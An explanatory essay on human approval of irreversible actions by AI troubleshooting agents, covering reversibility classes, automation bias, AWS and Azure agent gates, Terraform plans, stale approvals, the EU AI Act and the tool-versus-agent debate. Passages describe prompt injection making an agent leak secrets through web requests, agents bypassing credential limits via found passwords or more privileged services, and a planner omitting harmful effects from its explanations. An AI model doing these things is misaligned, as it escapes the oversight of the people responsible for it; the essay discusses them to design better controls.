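# Where to draw the line between AI diagnosis and human approval of irreversible changes

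## Diagnosis, plan, approval and execution as separate steps

Artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, query databases and run commands, now do a good deal of troubleshooting. An agent may investigate why a website is down, why a patient's blood values have shifted or why an insurance claim is inconsistent, and then propose a response. Often it can investigate freely but needs a person's approval before taking an irreversible step. This arrangement assumes that investigation can be cleanly separated from action and that a person who approves good proposals would reject bad ones. The first assumption mostly holds, with some exceptions. The second is weaker, since in experiments people miss most of the bad proposals they see.

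Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working, and customers get an error when they try to pay. An AI agent reads the logs and finds that the checkout service cannot save new orders because the database volume (the virtual disk that holds the database) is full. This account of what is wrong and why, given before anything changes, is the *diagnosis*. The agent then proposes a set of steps, which is the *plan*. It could enlarge the volume, which costs a little more each month but can be reversed later by moving the data to a smaller one. It could restart the service, which may free space used by temporary files but causes a short outage. Or it could delete old order records, which frees space at once but permanently loses the records if there is no other copy. *Execution* is carrying out a step so that something outside the AI changes, and an *approval gate* is a point at which execution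 stops until a person approves.

### The four stages

Engineers were dividing such work into stages long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes how to decide which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. It distinguishes four stages at which a machine can help: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action.

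In the shop, acquisition means collecting the error messages and the disk readings. Analysis means working out from them that the full volume is the cause. Selection means choosing among the bigger volume, the restart and the deletion, and implementation means running the command. Acquisition and analysis produce the diagnosis, and implementation is execution. Planning and approval both happen during selection, when the machine proposes a choice and a person confirms or refuses it.

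A designer can set the degree of automation separately at each stage, so that an agent can, for example, read logs freely but not delete anything. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, describe the ten-level automation scale that researchers have used since 1978. It runs from fully manual work to full automation. At the levels in between, the machine suggests, recommends or decides, and the person decides, approves or vetoes.

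Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* that each stage depends on the success of the one before. An early mistake therefore carries into the later stages. Suppose the volume filled up because a faulty program writes the same log line a thousand times a second. Deleting old orders would then delay the problem by perhaps an hour, and the shop would lose the records, yet the plan would look sensible to anyone who saw only the plan.

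Some stages are also better suited to automation than others. According to research that Akash and colleagues cite, help with acquisition and analysis can improve on unaided performance even when the machine is right only about 70% of the time. Help with the decision is riskier, because the person must either comply or not, and someone who trusts the machine too much will comply with a faulty choice. Irons and colleagues reviewed the literature and report that automating acquisition, analysis and implementation brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. Part of the reason is that when the machine decides, people tend to lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on and what will probably happen next. A person who then has to step in no longer knows enough to do it well.

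This result is a problem for the usual approval gate, where the machine chooses the action and a person confirms it, because choosing the action is the stage where automation works worst. But the result deserves only limited weight. The studies that Irons and colleagues cite for it date from 2014 to 2019, before there were language-model agents whose actions needed approval. Parasuraman and colleagues also recommended only low to moderate automation of both decision and implementation when the stakes are high, because a person may have to take over if the machine fails.

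### What makes a change irreversible

An irreversible change is one that nobody can undo in time and at acceptable cost with the means at hand. If restoring the shop's deleted orders from a backup takes two days and an auditor wants the records tomorrow, the deletion is irreversible in practice.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if recovering from it costs at most *k*. The definition has a weak and a strong version because both the action and the attempt to undo it can have several outcomes. The weak version considers the lowest-cost route back from each possible outcome of the action and requires the highest-cost of these routes to stay within *k*. The strong version requires even the highest-cost route that the recovery procedure could take to stay within *k*.

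Their example is an agent that shops for a user. Every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart can always be reversed at a cost of 1. After placing an order, the agent can cancel, search again and refill the cart for 3 if the item has not shipped, but recovery costs 12 if it has. Even the weak version therefore requires a budget of at least 12. On the strong version, the cost of recovery has no upper limit, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart. They suggest that an agent should turn to a human whenever it lacks an acceptable strong bound, since a weak bound shows only that recovery within that cost is possible.

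*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) names three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the party that acts must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Deleting a file normally meets all three if the file is under version control (a system that keeps every earlier version), but deleting the only copy fails the first. If a shop leaks a password on a web page, the third condition fails once an outsider has read it. The shop can limit the damage by taking the page down and changing the password, but restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure.

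A command's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich editor was lost in all three. They also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent has changed it. In all eight cases, restoring the saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the colleague's later work. The shop would have the same problem if it restored last night's database to recover the deleted records, because it would lose this morning's orders.

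Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a default rule for how much an agent may do alone. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Class | What puts an action here | Default rule | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Read the logs |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the exact earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy |
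| R2, compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed beforehand | Enlarge the volume |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access or availability also count | Ask every time | Restart the service |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act alone | Delete the only copy of old orders |

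The scheme places a restart one step below the destruction of records because it puts every change to availability in R3. This would surprise many engineers, and the authors concede that the class mixes two different things.

Other authors draw the classes differently and disagree about where a sent email belongs. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes and count a sent email as compensable, because one can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes and counts a sent email as irreversible, because the software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. Waghmare and Sufi would also call it irreversible if it delivers content to outsiders. Whether a correction counts as undoing a sent email depends largely on the email's content.

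People can classify the same tool differently even when the definitions are fixed. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels in the pair's registry of tools, the reviewed ratings matched the draft on only 75 and were higher on 67. Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so this is weak evidence about which labels are right. It does suggest that two careful organisations could use the same five classes and still put their gates in different places.

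Diagnosis can itself have effects. An agent that looks up an error message on the web sends out the address it requests, and an attacker who has planted instructions in something the agent reads can get it to put a secret into that address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore include a stricter mode in which, once the agent has read any data, every tool that could send data out counts as irreversible unless it sends only to approved destinations. They applied this mode to 29 recorded runs in which planted instructions had worked and they could identify the harmful action. It would have stopped that action for approval in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that stops only actions that write something. All of the difference came from treating web visits as possible leaks.

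The other complication is that doing nothing can be irreversible too. The classes grade only actions, so they leave out the effects of waiting. But customers buy elsewhere while the checkout is down, and a stroke patient loses brain tissue while the treatment plan waits for a signature. Holding a repair until an engineer wakes up to approve it will sometimes do more harm than making the repair without approval.

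### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, instead of checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and co-authors, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The European Union's AI Act describes it more briefly as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of an AI system, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses this wording.

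The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the engineer approves the deletion although the disk graph plainly shows a runaway log. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the agent does not mention that last night's backup failed, and the engineer, who would once have checked, does not. An approval gate can only guard against commission errors, because when the agent overlooks a problem, it proposes nothing for the engineer to review.

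*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA's Ames Research Center, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directives. In a simple flight simulation, half of 80 students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only their instruments. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but the instruments never were. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. These students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable, so blind faith does not explain their errors very well.

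Overall, the students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same mixture of benefit and harm with software that warns about drug errors. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect output raised them by 86.6%. So whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does, and that harm can be very large when a change is irreversible.

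Rubber-stamping is approving a proposal without examining it. It often accompanies automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but either can occur without the other. One engineer may study a proposal for ten minutes and still defer, while another approves it during a phone call with no opinion about the machine. One cause of rubber-stamping is approval fatigue, which Huang and Zhou (2026) describe in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* as people clicking by reflex once they get too many requests. This is not always foolish, since reading the next request closely can seem wasteful when the agent has been right the last two hundred times. Cutting the number of requests may help the person who has stopped reading but will do little for the one who reads and defers, and the approval log does not distinguish between them.

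### Five places for the line

Designers have five main places at which to put the line between machine and person, and products already differ in which they use.

1. *The AI stops at the diagnosis.* The agent reports that the volume is full and leaves the remedy to the engineer. The main reason is that people who have to work out a remedy themselves have no ready-made answer to lean on, although a wrong diagnosis can still mislead them.
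2. *The AI recommends and a person executes.* The agent writes out the command and the engineer runs it. The agent then needs no credentials that could do damage, so even an agent under an attacker's control cannot delete anything directly.
3. *A person approves the plan and the AI executes.* This is plan approval, one decision on the whole repair before work starts. The engineer sees how the steps fit together and decides while there is still time to think, but circumstances may have changed by the time the agent gets to the last step.
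4. *A person approves only irreversible steps.* The agent enlarges the volume by itself and stops before it deletes anything. This saves the engineer's attention for the decisions that most need it, provided that somebody has sorted the steps correctly.
5. *An automatic reviewer approves and people look afterwards.* The reviewer is a program, usually a second AI model, that allows or blocks each step in place of a person. The reason is speed and volume, since no engineer can read thousands of requests a day. Looking afterwards, however, only helps with changes that someone can still undo.

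The more familiar terms for human oversight are in, on and over the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These terms are useful but too coarse here, because an engineer who approves only irreversible steps is in the loop for a deletion and at most on the loop for everything else.

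That placement is also the most complex to implement. Huang and Zhou describe a gate that applies three rules in a fixed order. It blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The shop might forbid deleting backups, allow reading logs, and leave the old orders to the engineer. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a design that holds reversible changes in a buffer, where the software can undo them, and sends irreversible ones down a separate path. Both designs depend on classifying actions correctly. If someone lists a deletion as low-risk, for example, it never reaches the engineer.

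The shop can also change which actions are available to the agent. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model or planner cannot reduce the consequences of an action that is hard to undo, and that the remedy is to change the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default or postponing irreversible steps. The shop could replace the agent's command for deleting orders with one that moves them to cheap archive storage and deletes them thirty days later. The agent could then free the space immediately, and the engineer would have a month to notice that the real problem was a runaway log.

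## Where current products and laws place the line

Two of the largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, sell agents that do the kind of troubleshooting the shop needs. Both agents investigate without asking for approval and can now make changes, and both companies say their agent will not delete resources. They differ most on whether customers can turn approval off. AWS requires approval for every change, while Microsoft lets the customer choose and in some cases starts with approval off.

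### AWS requires approval for every change

Until August 2026, AWS's Ops Agent, launched as DevOps Agent, could investigate problems but not repair them. According to a security page AWS published in that period, the agent's tools could not alter resources, except to open tickets and support cases. The agent wrote a plan, and an engineer or a separate coding tool carried it out. AWS presented this restriction as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Instructions planted in a server log might mislead the diagnosis, but they could not make the agent change the infrastructure.

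On 25 August 2026 AWS added directed actions, which AWS's *What's new* defines as operations that someone explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that only read are available from the start, but a customer has to switch on those that create or modify anything. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature that week. The sequence runs as follows:

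1. An administrator registers a role, which is a named set of permissions that the agent can borrow, and switches on agent actions.
2. The agent investigates and writes a plan.
3. An operator tells the agent to carry out the plan. The agent names the operation it wants to run and asks for approval.
4. If the operator approves, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources it affects.
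5. The agent makes the change, and AWS's audit log records which operator approved it.

The role that AWS supplies for this purpose uses the *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which allows every operation on every resource, except in nine services that mostly handle accounts, identities and credentials. It also allows eight harmless operations from those services, such as listing roles. A security team that read only this policy would probably refuse to install it.

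But the agent never works with the whole role. AWS's guide, which Takayama quotes, calls the role a ceiling. The temporary credentials carry a second policy, and an operation goes through only if both policies allow it. AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and the second policy can contain nothing from outside that list. In set notation, where ∩ means that an operation must belong to every set:

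permitted operations = allowed by the role ∩ approved by the operator ∩ supported by AWS

Takayama ran into the third set by accident. In the first test, a firewall rule had been removed so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent investigated and proposed adding a rule. Its role allowed this, but the software blocked the step because AWS did not support it. In the second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered once the agent had added the route. Two demonstrations with faults from AWS's own sample scenario are little evidence of how often the agent is right. They do show that the agent can diagnose faults it is not able to fix, which is the purpose of separating diagnosis from execution.

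According to the same guide, the agent's built-in limits prevent it from deleting resources such as servers, storage buckets and database tables, even if its role allows deletion and the operator approves. The operator has to delete them using their own credentials. The limits also prevent the agent from changing the permission boundaries that constrain it, or from giving a role to another service, which could then do what the agent may not.

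AWS thus requires a person to approve an ordinary change, but to carry out a deletion themselves. Doing the deletion by hand takes the engineer a few more minutes, which may help, because someone who has to find the table and type its name has a little more chance to notice that it is the wrong one. However, an engineer in a hurry can still paste the agent's suggested command without reading it.

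The rule also covers less than the shop would want. Its examples are whole resources, but the old orders are rows inside a database, and deleting them leaves the database in place. Other operations destroy data without being called deletions. If an engineer shortens the retention period of a log archive from a year to a day, AWS treats the request as a settings change, then discards the older logs. The list of supported operations has to cover such cases one at a time.

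AWS has since widened what the agent can do. Its *Document history* has a 20 November entry for more actions in outside services, including the code hosts GitHub and GitLab, and a 2 December entry on how to run a plan one stage at a time, stop it midway and roll changes back. According to AWS's current features page, the agent shows the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps before the operator decides. Showing rollback steps is useful because a plan without any should make the operator suspicious, but the agent writes these steps, so the operator has to check them too.

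### Azure lets the customer choose, with conflicting defaults

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes for the agent. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes an action such as a restart, and shows buttons to approve or deny it. Only users with the administrator role for the agent can approve. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Another Microsoft page mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor.

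The defaults are confusing because a new agent starts in Review mode, but its incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode. Customers write response plans to tell the agent how to handle a certain kind of alert. The agent-wide mode applies only when a plan or task has no mode of its own.

Microsoft nevertheless recommends Review mode for production incidents, which are faults in the systems customers use. So a shop could create an agent, see that it is in Review mode, add a response plan for checkout failures without changing the mode, and end up with the opposite of what Microsoft recommends. The one safeguard is that a new agent has only read access, so it cannot repair anything until somebody grants it more. But a shop that wants repairs will grant that access, and the mode then determines whether the agent needs approval for them.

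Microsoft advises teams to start with Review, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it relies on little evidence. Suppose the agent proposes the same restart three times a week and the team approves all twelve proposals in four weeks. Even if all twelve were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 22% (at the 95% confidence level, since 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05). The approvals are even weaker evidence if the team clicked without reading.

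This hardly matters for a restart, because a needless one causes perhaps a minute of downtime. For a step that nobody can undo, even a 2% error rate might be intolerable, and a month of approvals could not rule it out. It would be better to ask first how much harm an action would do if it were wrong, and only then how often the team has approved it.

Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email, post to a chat channel or query an outside data source without approval, unless the customer adds a separate rule for that tool. Waghmare and Sufi class an email that gives outsiders new information as irreversible and scaling up a server as reversible, so by default Review mode can require approval for the server change but not for the email.

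Microsoft says the agent's delete and remove operations are "blocked entirely", but its detailed description limits this to `delete` and `remove` commands in Azure's command-line tool. The agent never runs these commands, and returns an error that sends the user to the web portal. It also blocks every command for Key Vault, the service that stores passwords and keys, and respects locks that administrators have placed on resources.

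A rule about command names leaves it unclear whether some deletions are blocked. Azure has a deployment option called complete mode, which removes any resource in a group that is missing from the submitted template, and the command that starts it contains the word `create`. Microsoft also lets the agent trigger workflows in other systems, which may have their own credentials and delete whatever those credentials allow. Customers should test cases like these before relying on the word "entirely". The same Microsoft page also states that only the agent's permissions constrain its actions, and then lists the blocks, so it does not describe the permissions or the blocks very carefully.

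### Why withheld credentials bind an agent

A customer could try to get the same protection by writing "never delete anything without asking" in the agent's instructions. This will often work, but nothing outside the language model enforces the instruction. The model processes it along with all the other text it receives, such as log lines, web pages and error messages, and all of that text affects its next step. The model may stop following the instruction in a long session, treat a case as an exception, or give more weight to a planted sentence claiming that the owner has already agreed.

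When an agent asks a cloud service to delete a database, the service checks whose credential signed the request and whether that identity has permission to delete it. The check doesn't take the agent's instructions or reasoning as input, so the agent's arguments can't change the result. If the permission is missing, the request fails, whether the agent was confused, under an attacker's influence or sure that it was right. In its guidance on limiting access, AWS calls permission policies "the only way to truly limit" what the agent can reach.

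This protection also has gaps. The agent may find a password in a file and use it instead of its own credentials. It may also get a service with more permissions to act for it, which is why AWS bans passing roles. A credential can't restrict the agent more precisely than the permission system allows. If a database has a single permission for changing rows, an agent allowed to correct one customer's address can also overwrite every address in the table.

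The same AWS guidance warns that an agent with too little read access may miss causes in supporting systems. If the shop's agent could see the checkout service but not the database volume, it would never find that the volume was full. The diagnosing agent therefore needs broad read access and no ability to make changes, but broad read access also exposes it to planted text and gives it secrets to leak.

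Temporary credentials issued only after approval are a compromise between the second and fourth places for the line. The agent can only recommend until the operator approves, and then it can take only the approved action. An attacker who controls the agent's output must still get a harmful proposal past a person, so the protection depends on how carefully that person reviews it. Under AWS's older design, planted text couldn't reach the infrastructure this way, though it could still put a bad command into a plan for an engineer to run.

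AWS has also begun to offer an alternative to human approval. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that AWS released a preview of a service called AWS Greenlight on 1 December 2026. A customer defines what an agent may do, the service turns this into formal rules, and automated reasoning (software that proves statements by mathematical logic) verifies that the agent cannot break them. The commercial motive, according to Wheatley, is that many users feel waiting for a human defeats the purpose of automation.

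Such a proof is much stronger than an instruction, and it holds even for cases that nobody thought to test. It also differs from an automatic reviewer such as the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a second model makes a judgement that may be wrong. But it shows only that the agent's actions follow the rule, not that its diagnosis is right. The shop could have a rule that the agent may delete orders only if they are more than three years old and a backup exists. Even if the service proved that the agent always obeys this rule, the agent could still delete orders that old every hour because of a runaway log.

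### Magentic-UI, pull requests and Terraform

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that Microsoft Research released in 2025, is an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files together with its user. It first writes a plan, which the user can edit and must accept, and later stops for approval before certain irreversible actions.

The developer labels each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks for approval before every "always" action and takes "never" actions without asking. For each "maybe" action, a language model judges whether approval is needed. The "maybe" label exists because a click on a web page may open a menu or place an order, and the agent can only tell which from the page itself.

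This is more flexible than a fixed list and saves the user many pointless questions. But the hard cases fall in the middle class, where the gate depends on a model's judgement. If the model mistakes a button that submits an order for one that shows a preview, the user is never asked to approve the order. A sensible developer would put the actions that could do the most harm in the first class, even if most of them turn out to be harmless.

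The pull-request route is older and comes from software development. The agent edits a copy of the code or configuration, not the running system, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the main version. A reviewer sees the changed lines next to the old ones, automatic tests run, and a person decides whether to merge. A separate program, with credentials the agent lacks, then deploys the merged version.

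For the shop, the agent might propose a one-line change that stops the faulty program from repeatedly writing the same log line. This suits the method well because the reviewer can read the change itself rather than the agent's description of it, and a later pull request can restore the old line. But the method is slower than pressing a button, and the shop may not be able to wait for a colleague's review if its checkout is down at three in the morning.

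Because code is easy to restore, reviewers can also mistake a destructive change for a reversible one. If a pull request drops a column from the orders table, reverting it brings back the old code but not the column's contents. The request looks like any other, so an organisation that approves changes through pull requests still needs to mark the few that destroy data, for example by requiring a second reviewer for files that alter the database.

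HashiCorp's Terraform separates planning infrastructure changes from applying them. The user describes in a file what infrastructure should exist. The `plan` command compares this description with Terraform's record of what exists and lists what it would create, change, replace or destroy. The `apply` command makes these changes after the user types "yes" or passes it a saved plan. An agent can write the description and run `plan`, while a person or a separate program with stronger credentials runs `apply`.

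The plan's main advantage is that ordinary software lists the effects, rather than the model that proposed the change. Suppose the agent edits one setting of the shop's database and calls this a small adjustment. If that setting cannot be changed on a running database, Terraform would have to destroy the database and create an empty one. The plan marks this as a replacement and counts one resource to destroy, so an attentive engineer will see it however confidently the agent described the change.

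An inattentive reviewer may miss a resource replacement in a Terraform plan, since the plan for a large system can run to hundreds of lines. Terraform also has a setting, `prevent_destroy`, that makes any plan fail if it would destroy the marked resource. The setting is in the same file as the resource, so an agent that removes the whole entry also removes the protection. It therefore guards well against accidents but rather badly when an agent may edit the file and the reviewer does not read the edit.

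### When the facts change after approval

An approval is a judgement about a situation, which can change before the agent acts. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of old orders at 14:00, after checking that last night's backup contains them. The agent has earlier steps to finish and reaches the deletion at 14:40. By then, a colleague has found that the backup is damaged. The approval is now stale because the engineer would no longer agree to the deletion, even though the operation and target are exactly what they approved and the credentials are valid.

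Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It also arises when people approve each other's work, but agents make it worse in two ways. A plan may contain many steps, so the last one runs long after the decision. An agent may also wait hours for an answer, so the engineer who responds is reading a description of the system that is hours old.

An approval can therefore become wrong between the time a person gives it and the time the agent uses it. A log that records only who approved and when will not show this.

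The remedy is to tie the approval to the facts that justified it. When the engineer approves, the software records the operation, the target and a short list of conditions, then checks the conditions again just before execution. If any no longer holds, the approval lapses and the agent must ask again. For the deletion, the conditions might be that a tested backup contains the orders, that no auditor has asked for the orders, and that the volume is still nearly full. The last condition matters because a colleague may already have enlarged the volume, which would make the deletion unnecessary even if it were safe.

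Choosing these conditions is difficult. If the software required the disk to be exactly 97.3% full, as it was at 14:00, every approval would lapse within seconds and the engineer would have to keep approving the same change. If it checked only that the table still existed, it would miss the damaged backup. An expiry time is simpler and worth having, but it limits only the age of the approval, and a backup can fail in the first minute.

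Even a check immediately before the action leaves a short gap in which the condition can change. To close it, the system that makes the change has to test the condition and make the change as one indivisible operation. Many databases can do this for facts they store. For example, a request can include a record's version number and succeed only if the record still has that version. This can't work for the auditor's intentions, because they are not in the database.

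Existing designs deal with the problem to different degrees.

| Design | What the person approves | What carries it out | What guards against changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Ops Agent | Each change | The agent, with temporary credentials | The agent checks that the action is safe just before running it |
| Azure SRE Agent in Review mode | Each infrastructure change | The agent, with its standing permissions | The agent checks for locks beforehand and verifies the result afterwards |
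| Magentic-UI | The plan, then the actions judged irreversible | The agent | The second approval comes close to the action |
| Pull request | The changed lines | A separate deployment program | The code host can cancel an approval when someone adds new edits, if the owner has switched this on |
| Terraform with a saved plan | The list of effects | Terraform | Terraform rejects the plan if its own record of the system has changed since |

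Terraform's check is the most definite of these, but it compares Terraform's records, not the actual infrastructure. If a colleague changes the database through the web console after the plan is made, Terraform's record stays the same and the saved plan still counts as current. Similarly, the check on pull requests detects new edits to the code but not a damaged backup. Both checks catch changes to the proposal or its records, which are easier to detect than changes in the reasons for it.

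### A budget for irreversible effects

All these gates check one action or plan at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many of them. Suppose the shop lets its agent delete up to 1,000 old log files at a time without asking, because losing so few hardly matters. The agent could do this forty times in a month and delete 40,000 files without ever exceeding the limit.

One proposed answer is a budget for cumulative irreversible effects. The system assigns each action *i* a cost *c*ᵢ according to how much it destroys or commits for good, adds up the costs so far, and lets the agent continue alone only while the total stays within a limit *B*:

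*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*

When the next action would exceed the limit, the agent stops and asks a person. This budget limits how much permanent change can accumulate before a person looks, and no recovery takes place. The budget of Canonaco and colleagues instead limits the resources that recovery from a single action may take.

A budget for irreversible changes gives the reviewer fewer and more meaningful decisions. Instead of answering forty requests to delete log files, the reviewer makes one decision about a month of deletions and can see the total. An agent with a wrong diagnosis also tends to repeat its mistake, and a budget stops it after a known amount of loss, even if each action looks harmless.

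The difficulty is deciding how much each action counts, because deleted files, sent emails and spent money have no common unit. If several agents use the same systems, they also need a shared limit, because ten agents could each stay within their own limits and together do ten times the damage.

Adding up the harm of each action separately can also badly underestimate the total. Orders deleted from the live database can be recovered while the backup exists, and deleting the backup is harmless while the live database exists. Each deletion might count for almost nothing on its own, but together they destroy the records. A budget therefore has to measure an action's harm based on the current state of the system, including what earlier actions have removed. That requires the same knowledge of the facts as a fresh approval.

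### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The law is less specific than any of these products. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, or serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, as well as many systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's troubleshooting agent is most likely not high-risk under the Act. A system that checks insurance claims might not be either, since the Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment but not claims handling.

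For a high-risk system, the provider has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
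- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. A hospital could comply by letting the system act while a nurse watches and can stop it, if that oversight is proportionate to the risk. Article 14 also does not distinguish between reversible and irreversible changes, though a provider would have trouble arguing that a person can "reverse" an output whose effects nobody can undo.

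The Article does require something like an approval gate in one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Exceptions apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where, under EU or national law, the requirement is considered disproportionate. Separate verification matters because a second person who merely countersigns the first one's decision adds little.

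The mention of automation bias is unusual for a statute, and welcome, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency. Awareness may not be enough to resist it. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that the aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its false directives. A warning on the approval screen might satisfy the Article without helping overseers catch more errors. Another article of the Act goes a little further and obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

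These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as sorting emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

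## The argument for AI that advises and does not act

Long before cloud companies sold troubleshooting agents, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, debated whether a powerful AI should act at all. Some wanted to draw the line at one of the first two places, where the AI only diagnoses the problem or recommends a step, and a person acts. They had in mind systems far more capable than people, so some of their worries look excessive for an agent that repairs a checkout, but their question about what human approval adds also matters for weaker systems.

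### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known version of this argument is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he did not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on how to give a superhuman AI safe goals. He compared two kinds of program, an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and other actions that score well.

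Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. The program may process a request incorrectly and rank the wrong route first, but it gains nothing if the driver accepts, so he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He thought programmers could separate calculating the best action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software.

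Some people told Karnofsky that even a tool must collect data, which is a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data as given, and can recommend collecting more and explain why. The shop's agent has more freedom than this, since it chooses which logs and web pages to read. Karnofsky also expected people to stop reviewing particular data-collection steps once those steps had proved reliable. Microsoft now gives much the same advice about restarts.

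Others objected that somebody would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone that reckless would ignore the Institute's safety theory too, so the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair point against the Institute, but it doesn't explain how anyone would enforce such measures.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a researcher at the Institute, argued that the tool was nearly as hard to make safe as the agent because most of the machinery is the same. Both programs must work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, and search for a good plan among far more possibilities than they could ever examine. The tool must also explain the plan. Having the user carry out the plan removes none of these requirements. Although Yudkowsky does not put it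 this way, it follows that much of the danger lies in the plan, since a harmful plan still does harm when the user carries it out.

Users often can't tell whether a plan is harmful. Yudkowsky imagines a planner that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The people using it can't even verify for themselves how the protein would fold. Programs now predict folding well, but they are AI systems too, and judging a drug requires knowing much more than how the protein folds.

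Requiring an understandable explanation is of limited help, because the program has to choose among explanations by some standard. If the shop's tool favours the explanation that leads to the quickest recovery, it would tend to leave out last night's failed backup, since engineers hesitate when they read about one. If it favours the explanation that proves accurate, it could report that the orders are beyond recovery, and the report would come true because the engineer would stop trying to recover them.

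In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky proposed a way round this. The program calculates a plan. A fixed procedure that does not optimise anything then prints the plan in readable form and answers questions about its effects. People inspect the plan, adjust the program until the plan looks safe, and carry it out by other means. They automate more only after many such rounds.

Yudkowsky replied that every plan has countless effects, so something must select the ones worth mentioning. A plan to free storage space might overwrite everyone's music. A program that does not know people value their music might not list this as an effect, and one that lists every effect would never finish. Karnofsky thought developers had generally managed to build interfaces that make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be much of a precedent.

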